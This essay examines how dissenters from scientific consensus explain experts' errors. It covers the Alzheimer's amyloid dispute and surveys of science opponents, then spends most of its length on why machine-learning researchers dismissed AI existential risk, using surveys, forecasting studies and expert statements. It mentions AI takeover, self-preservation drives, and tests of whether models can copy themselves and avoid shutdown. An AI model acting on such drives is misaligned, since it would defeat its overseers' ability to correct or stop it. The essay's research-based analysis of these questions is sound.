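Nobody yet knows whether the dissenters in Alzheimer's research are right. Since the 1980s, the leading theory has been that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid set off the disease. Good evidence supports the theory, including rare mutations that raise amyloid levels and cause Alzheimer's before age 65. But some old people die with large amounts of amyloid in their brains and no sign of dementia, and for decades drugs that removed it helped mice but not patients.

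Critics say Alzheimer's research kept to the amyloid hypothesis because supporters of the hypothesis reviewed the grant proposals, judged the papers and chose the conference speakers. With so much competition for money, one hostile review could get a proposal rejected. Early rejections also led to later ones. In 1991 the neurobiologist Ruth Itzhaki found herpes virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's, and several journals rejected her paper. In 2010 a reviewer of one of her funding proposals complained that few of her papers had appeared in leading journals.

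This closely resembles Duesberg's complaint about peer review, but here some of the accused partly agree. Dennis Selkoe, a prominent amyloid researcher, doesn't think anyone deliberately blocked other approaches, but he has no doubt that broader research would have brought more progress. The journalist Charles Piller also claims that fraudulent research supported the theory, in an extract from his book *Doctored* published as *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*. Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025) criticises the book for insinuating that much of the fraud served an arrogant "cabal".

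The first clearly positive results from large antibody trials appeared in 2023. In one trial, van Dyck and colleagues gave 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's a placebo or lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points on the placebo. Their decline was 27 percent slower, though patients may not notice a difference of 0.45 points, and about one in eight of those treated developed brain swelling. A trial of another antibody, donanemab, had similar results. Amyloid seems to contribute to the disease, but removing it at this stage does not prevent most of the decline. Supporters of the theory can say that treatment started too late, and critics can say that something else causes most of the damage.

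Researchers still disagree about what went wrong. Guth (2026) reviews 567 trials and blames entrenched grant and editorial panels, regulators' habits and companies' reluctance to abandon their investments. But he finds that drugs aimed at inflammation, metabolism and other targets failed as uniformly as those aimed at amyloid, though "uniformly" seems too strong given lecanemab. If amyloid's supporters had been holding back a cure, we might expect some of the alternatives that reached trials to have worked. Itzhaki's approach has fared no better so far. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University reported that a herpes antiviral had not slowed early Alzheimer's.

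Critics can reply that the alternatives reached trials with too little basic research behind them. The critics may well be right that amyloid research got too much of the funding, but that could be true even if amyloid causes the disease. To show that the theory is false, or that another one is better, they need evidence about the disease itself.

### What people who reject a consensus know

Duesberg and Fleischmann were accomplished scientists, but most people who reject a scientific consensus are not. In 2022 Nicholas Light and colleagues published five studies comparing what such people know with what they think they know. *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022) describes the first two, in which 3,249 American adults each gave their opinion on one of seven issues, such as vaccination, genetically modified food or nuclear power. They rated their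 understanding of that issue from 1 to 7, then answered 34 true-or-false questions about general science. People more opposed to the consensus tended to rate their understanding higher and score lower on the test.

They don't seem to have been merely boasting. In a third study, 1,173 people could bet on scoring above average, and those more opposed to the consensus tended to win less money. Two studies in 2020, with 501 and 695 people, found similar patterns for COVID-19 vaccines and public health measures. But the vaccine study took place in July, before any vaccine was available, so reluctant participants weren't yet rejecting a consensus about a tested product.

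Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* reports that the pattern did not appear for climate change, evolution or the Big Bang, three of the eight issues studied. Testing people on how many legs insects have also can't show whether they understand the arguments about genetically modified food.

*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,051 British adults about genetics. People who strongly supported or opposed the science thought they understood it better than people in the middle did, but only the strong supporters' confidence was justified. The most hostile groups had only 47 people on one question and 29 on the other.

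These surveys give us reason to discount a layperson's feeling of having spotted the experts' mistake, but they help little in judging scientists who dissent. Duesberg would surely have done well on Light's test, and he had far better credentials in virology than Marshall, a trainee, had in the study of ulcers.

### Comparing the two groups

The dissenters who were wrong gave much the same kinds of explanation as those who were right.

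| Explanation | Dissenters who were right | Dissenters who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Marshall: drug companies protected their sales | Duesberg: officials and virologists needed a new epidemic. Cold-fusion advocates: physicists protected their budgets |
| Dogma | Marshall: specialists wouldn't question the acid theory | Duesberg: peer review punished doubt |
| Too narrow a view of the evidence | Wegener: geologists ignored other fields | Duesberg: AIDS researchers relied on correlations |
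| A particular technical mistake | Aerosol scientists: the rule about particle size was wrong | HIV dissenters: the definition of AIDS was circular. Mallove: MIT mishandled its data |

The successful explanations weren't consistently more specific or easier to test, either. Mallove's charge against MIT was more precise than anything Marshall said about drug companies. The claim that the definition of AIDS created its link with HIV was as testable as the aerosol scientists' claim about particle size. The difference is that the physics of small particles supported the aerosol scientists, while the deaths of haemophiliacs refuted the HIV dissenters.

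Willingness to be tested doesn't reliably distinguish dissenters who were wrong from those who were right. Duesberg applied for money to test his theory about nitrites, while Semmelweis, who was right, neglected experiments that might have persuaded his colleagues. Duesberg kept his main claim after strong evidence had turned against it, and cold fusion's defenders could dismiss a failed replication by appealing to the motives of whoever reported it, a typical way to shield a theory from contrary evidence. But Wegener, who was right that the continents move, also held on to some bad ideas about what moved them.

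First-order evidence was therefore almost the only way to tell these cases apart. An outsider who couldn't assess that evidence might still have noticed what happened when other scientists tried to check the claims. Some of Marshall's critics set out to prove him wrong and ended up studying his bacterium. Many laboratories rushed to reproduce cold fusion, and most gave up. This sign can take a long time to appear, however, and Wegener died decades before it would have favoured him.

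Six cases are too few to show that error theories never help. Even if all four successful error theories shared a feature that both failed ones lacked, the pattern could be chance. If four of the six had the feature at random, they would be exactly the successful four one time in fifteen. The two failures are also unusual, because Duesberg and the cold-fusion chemists became famous partly for their good credentials and some plausible early evidence. They probably resemble successful dissenters more than ordinary cranks do, so a wider sample might reveal a difference between successful and failed error theories that doesn't appear here.

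A fairer comparison would start with forgotten dissenters. The conference that rejected Marshall's report in 1983 also rejected several other submissions. It would help to know which of those contradicted the experts, how their authors explained the rejection, and whether any turned out to be right.

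## How has machine-learning researchers' dismissal of AI risk been explained?

Evidence settled the disputes over ulcers and HIV, but people still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Those who fear such a catastrophe have long had to explain why the researchers building AI seemed so unworried. They have offered at least seven explanations, but several assume that researchers are more dismissive than surveys have found.

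### What researchers said in surveys

In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists on the risk that machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming" (Michie's summary, quoted in Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

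In a poll in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then gave probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, later asked a similar question of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

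| Survey | Responses (share of those invited) | Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | mean 8% |
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups polled | 170 (31%) | mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (about 14%) | median 5%, mean 9% |

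Müller and Bostrom's overall figure is higher than that for the most-cited authors because most of the other respondents had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI and were more worried. A separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers found less concern. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports its median as 2 percent and its mean as 7 percent, and 11 percent of respondents were certain that the outcome would be good.

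The wording of the question affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of its respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent again, but a mean of 16.2 percent. The gap suggests that a minority gave very high numbers.

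People who ignored these surveys may have been less worried than those who answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 invitation because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have given such a high chance, the share among everyone invited was only 5 to 7 percent. This assumption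 is extreme, but the response rate is too low to rule it out.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and leaves them no room to describe their concerns in their own way. In mid-2024 they sent a different survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, and another 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were more common answers. About 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

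These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the open question measures which risk is most on people's minds, while the AI Impacts questions measure how likely they think one particular risk is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem.

Opinion seems to have shifted since then, although the recent evidence comes from different groups. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In *Forecasting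 Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, a threshold far short of extinction.

So at least since 2016, the typical researcher who answered these surveys has not treated the risk as negligible. Luke Muehlhauser, who thought a catastrophe more likely than not, was still dissenting, since 50 percent is very different from 5. But a 5 percent chance of extinction does not justify ignoring the subject, and many researchers agreed. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), 48 percent of the 2016 respondents wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and only 12 percent wanted a lower one. If most of them still worked on something else, explaining that choice would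 not require an error theory.

### The prominent sceptics

The outright dismissals came mostly from well-known individuals. In November 2014 Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A panel convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence wrote in September 2016 that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

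Some of them have kept to this position. In 2023 Ng still said he could not see how AI would lead to human extinction. In June of that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and he was just as blunt in The Wall Street Journal in October 2024. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warned publicly in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. The most famous researchers were therefore sharply divided in public by then. An outsider who listened to Brooks and Ng in 2015 would have heard more confidence than the surveys support.

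### Mistakes about the pace

A researcher might dismiss the risk because powerful AI seems far away, or because it seems safe however soon it arrives. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, relied on the first reason in a September 2016 article for MIT Technology Review. He had asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. According to the article's headline, experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. In a reply that November, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats.

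Hinton was worried about AI before he thought it was near. In a New Yorker article of November 2015, he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he was pessimistic about how governments would use it. When Bostrom asked why he worked on it anyway, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 percent.

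There is now good evidence that researchers underestimated the pace of AI progress. Their combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. Respondents to that survey, by Grace and colleagues, also expected it to take 22 years before AI had an even chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, and 27 years for long-unsolved problems. It took about three years. Claude discovered the algorithm behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams's refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis in October 2026, and an OpenAI model produced the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Aaronson describes.

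One popular explanation is that earlier failures had made the field cautious. The founders of AI made grand promises in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the results in an influential report, and Britain cut its funding. A second boom collapsed in the late 1980s. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that academics and funders then came to regard "AI" as an embarrassing label. Müller and Bostrom write that general AI became a distant ideal for a field that mostly worked on specific problems.

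A researcher trained in those years would have learned that bold forecasts, unlike timid ones, damage careers. If this explanation is right, forecasts should be too late more often than too early, and they should change abruptly when a public success makes boldness respectable. Researchers who lived through a collapse should also be more cautious than those who entered the field after 2012, when neural networks began to succeed.

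Yudkowsky gave another explanation in an October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Somebody reported it in only 38 percent of groups of three, though the figure would have been 98 percent if each member had acted independently and been as likely to report it as a person alone. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent of participants reported it.

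People in a group hide their unease while they check whether anyone else is alarmed, so everyone looks calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave the building without embarrassment, and that nothing would do the same for AI. He expected researchers to keep saying that general AI was decades away until it was very close, partly because they judged the distance by how hard they found it to make their own tools work. Even inventors can misjudge how close their technology is. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

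If this theory is right, researchers should express more concern in anonymous surveys than in front of their colleagues, and concern should spread quickly once respected people admit to it. A researcher who privately expects trouble but keeps quiet has no false belief, so the theory explains silence better than error. It can explain error when other researchers take that silence as evidence that there is nothing to fear.

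In 2020, Etzioni disagreed that there would be no warning. He proposed several "canaries", such as fully self-driving cars, that would show superintelligence was getting closer. Yudkowsky has become far more pessimistic since 2017. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on April 1, 2022, he announced a strategy of "death with dignity" for his research institute, ostensibly as a joke. According to Kraus, he wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of making AI safe. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

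### Mistakes about the danger

Mistakes about the pace of progress can't explain all of the low numbers. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that highly capable AI would exist at some point, and the most-cited authors still gave only an 8 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They may have expected gradual progress after that point, since their median estimate for machines greatly surpassing humans within two years of matching them was 5 percent. But even a slow transition could end badly, so anyone who thinks 8 percent is much too low needs an explanation for why these researchers misjudged the danger itself.

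It is also less clear that there is an error to explain. Events so far can't show that a 5 percent chance of extinction is too low, the way they can for a forecast about theorems. The remaining explanations therefore describe what could have led researchers to underestimate the danger, if they did.

The physicist Stephen Hawking, with Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in The Independent in May 2014 that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". In films, the machines usually become conscious and attack their makers out of hatred. A researcher who knows that a program has no hatred can reject that story and conclude that there is no danger. But the usual argument for danger requires only a very capable system whose goals differ from ours. If science fiction misled researchers, their dismissals should mostly be about malice, consciousness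 and robots. Brooks wrote about "malevolent" AI, Ng about "evil" AI, and the Stanford panel contrasted its view with the movies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, one respondent worried about how people use AI rather than about a "gone-rogue AI" like HAL 9000 or Skynet.

Muehlhauser explains the dismissal in *Is my view contrarian?* by saying that AI experts know a great deal about current methods but have seldom read or thought much about long-term effects. They resemble Lewis's astronomers, who were not experts on engines. If he is right, researchers who know the arguments should be more worried than those who don't, and reading the arguments should raise concern. In one survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least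 concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. But people who already think a subject is silly are unlikely to read about it, so the lack of concern could instead be causing the unfamiliarity.

The surveys contain another sign that many researchers had not thought the questions through. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Answers that depend so heavily on wording are weak evidence of a considered view, whether they are about dates or extinction.

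Familiarity with the arguments doesn't always lead to agreement, though. Vincent Müller, who helped run the 2012–13 poll, and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for existential risk fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Muehlhauser himself, who later worked on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspected in 2014 that he was more pessimistic than most careful people who had thought hard about the question.

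Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks researchers dismiss the risk partly out of defensiveness. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he discusses the Stanford panel's suggestion that superhuman machines are probably impossible. For decades, AI researchers had defended the possibility of such machines against philosophers like Dreyfus. Russell suspects that they changed their position because they saw warnings about risk as an attack on their field. He finds this an odd defence, since it defends the field by saying that it will never succeed. He compares these researchers to a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff while assuring the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

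This theory predicts that researchers will be more sceptical of powerful AI when somebody raises its dangers than when they are describing its benefits or applying for money. It also predicts that they will receive warnings from outsiders, such as Hawking, less well than the same warnings from colleagues. Russell has since continued to make the case, in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 and in a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and others, which called for stronger preparation for extreme risks.

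Bengio, unusually, explains his own mistake. In a January 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of the science. In an August 2023 post, and in interviews since, he says that researchers find it hard to accept that work they have always thought of as beneficial might do great harm. He had come across the arguments years earlier, through Russell's book and his own students, but had not taken them seriously enough because he wanted to feel good about his work. If this explanation is right, resistance should be strongest among researchers with the longest careers in AI, and knowing the arguments should not be enough to overcome it.

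Bengio's account is more credible than a charge against an opponent would be, because people seldom gain anything by confessing to a bias. But people may be as bad at recognising their past biases as their present ones. Bengio also says that ChatGPT led him to shorten his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between five and twenty years. If that changed his mind, he may earlier have been mainly wrong about the pace of progress, and pride may have made it easier to avoid checking. He has since chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, and founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, in June 2025.

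The most familiar explanation is money. O'Donovan and colleagues say that, in general, we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. AI researchers' salaries, shares and grants depend on continued enthusiasm for AI, and a researcher who concluded that the work was too dangerous might have to give it up. If such interests shape belief, researchers in companies should be less worried than those in universities, and people should become more worried after they leave. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

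Financial interest can also silence people without changing their minds. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. But many people now speak out while still employed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. The same week, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought both companies were "gambling with our lives". Pachocki had also signed the July statement, whose signatories say that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The signatories may keep building AI because of their incentives, but they don't seem to believe that doing so is safe.

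## How well do the explanations of that dismissal stand up?

If people dismiss the risk from AI because they haven't studied the arguments for it, studying those arguments should make them worry more. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how well people predict events, tested this with 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

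### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in a tournament the year before. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and paid for this study, recommended or approved many of them.

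The groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants' forecasts hardly changed. The median sceptic's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even these small changes overstate the effect of the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

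Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, each group described the other's case much as the other group did. They call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since there were only 22 participants and some of them still thought the other side had misunderstood them. People can also summarise an argument without appreciating its force.

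Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. If the answer was yes, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent.

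The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work. The median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause one of several disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

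Different habits of reasoning lay behind this. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group thought many things would have to go right for people to survive alongside something more intelligent, since many large mammals had died out after humans arrived. Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25 to 6 percent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecast.

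So unfamiliarity with the arguments is a poor explanation of these sceptics' views. The study is weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers, because few of the sceptics were AI experts and the organisers chose people who already disagreed.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put the question to AI experts more directly. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Of them, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract exaggerates the experts' ignorance by saying that only 21 percent had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests,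 or had only heard the term.

Experts who knew these ideas were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. The handful of AI safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, could alone have produced much of that correlation.

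A correlation can't show whether ignorance causes the lack of worry, but Field also ran an experiment, which randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the warnings had a clear effect on what people believed. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short excerpt is also a weak test of what a year of study might do.

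People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means. 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have held both views, and it would be hard to call them dismissive.

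Field's data would support the opposite error theory about as well. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning, so a sceptic could say they worry because they don't understand how the systems work. The survey gives neither explanation much support, because its response rate was about 10 percent and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

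### How the forecasts have fared

The evidence about the pace of progress is much better. The institute recruited its sceptics from a 2022 tournament, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the progress AI actually made.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
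|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' expectations over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because general improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the fair ratio is much smaller. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions.

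The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

In another of the institute's studies, published in July 2025, most of the biology and biosecurity specialists surveyed expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. Testing indicated that a model had done so by April 2025.

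Progress has continued since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

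Even people known for expecting rapid progress have been surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate when a company would do better to rely entirely on AIs for research than on the best human researchers. Earlier in 2026, the most bullish of them gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down.

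Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

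Models are also improving unevenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Many experts and forecasters therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve, but this does not by itself show that catastrophe is likely. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) moves quickly from fast progress to catastrophe in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, happens within about a year, he expects it to go badly and probably to kill everyone. He may be right, but he needs a further argument about what such systems would do.

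To see how much the pace matters, suppose that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The chance of one by 2100 is then the chance that powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive. The median sceptic already put the chance of its arrival at 90 percent. Becoming certain of it would raise a 0.12 percent forecast only to about 0.13 percent.

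Speed could matter more to sceptics who were counting on plenty of time. One, whom the researchers call James, said he would see the risk quite differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later. For the wider list of disasters, the median sceptic put the chance at 7.6 percent before 2100, 12 percent in the following century and 20 percent after that. Sceptics who used to expect the relevant developments after 2100, and now expect them before, should move some of the probability forward too. Sceptics whose main reason was the difficulty of killing every last human have less reason to change.

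The accuracy scores don't settle who is right about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, people who did better on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

### Explanations for the people who worry

Sceptics have their own error theories about people who fear AI, and one of them is selection. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to make a career of preventing it, so a survey of AI safety researchers will find a lot of worry whether or not it is justified. Field asked people to rate their agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, other academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Selection would produce this gap, but so would studying a real danger. Machine learning has a selection effect too, because people who expect AI to end badly may not want to build it.

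Others point to funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, has argued since 2023 that a few rich donors created a network of organisations to spread fear of AI. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy came to make AI safety a priority. Its staff held informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom or the staff of Yudkowsky's institute.

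A funder who mostly consults people who are already worried may well fund others who share that worry. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried before this money arrived, so it can't explain their worry. It could help explain why so many people now work on the problem.

A third explanation is social isolation. A sceptic in the collaboration, under the alias Blake, complained that the concerned group spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, provide some evidence for this from the 2022 tournament. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

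However, the usual argument for AI risk predicts the same pattern, since it says the danger will come from systems more capable than today's. A more telling finding from Karger and colleagues is that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. Nothing in the case for AI risk implies that, but it would be natural for people who mostly talk to others who agree with them.

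The investor Marc Andreessen compared the movement to an apocalyptic cult in a June 2023 essay. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, because such predictions make the technology seem immensely powerful. If people worried mainly because they were attached to a story about the end of the world, good news shouldn't reassure them much. Yet three of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts when governments and the public began to respond, and none raised theirs. The sample is small, but the result counts somewhat against the comparison with a cult.

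The accusation of commercial hype has become common. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulation that would favour it. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation the following month, after the company reported that hackers had used its model to carry out a largely automated cyberattack. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review's article on METR's results noted that Anthropic had just had a very successful stock-market flotation.

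The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are among the best-known critics of AI hype, blame companies, researchers and journalists for it in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). But their main reply to fears of catastrophe is about AI itself. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), they argue that new abilities usually take decades to spread through an economy, because organisations have to change how they work, and that this leaves time to find and fix problems. This argument could be correct even if nobody who worries about AI is biased. Kapoor said in November 2026 that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

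### The same tests for both sides

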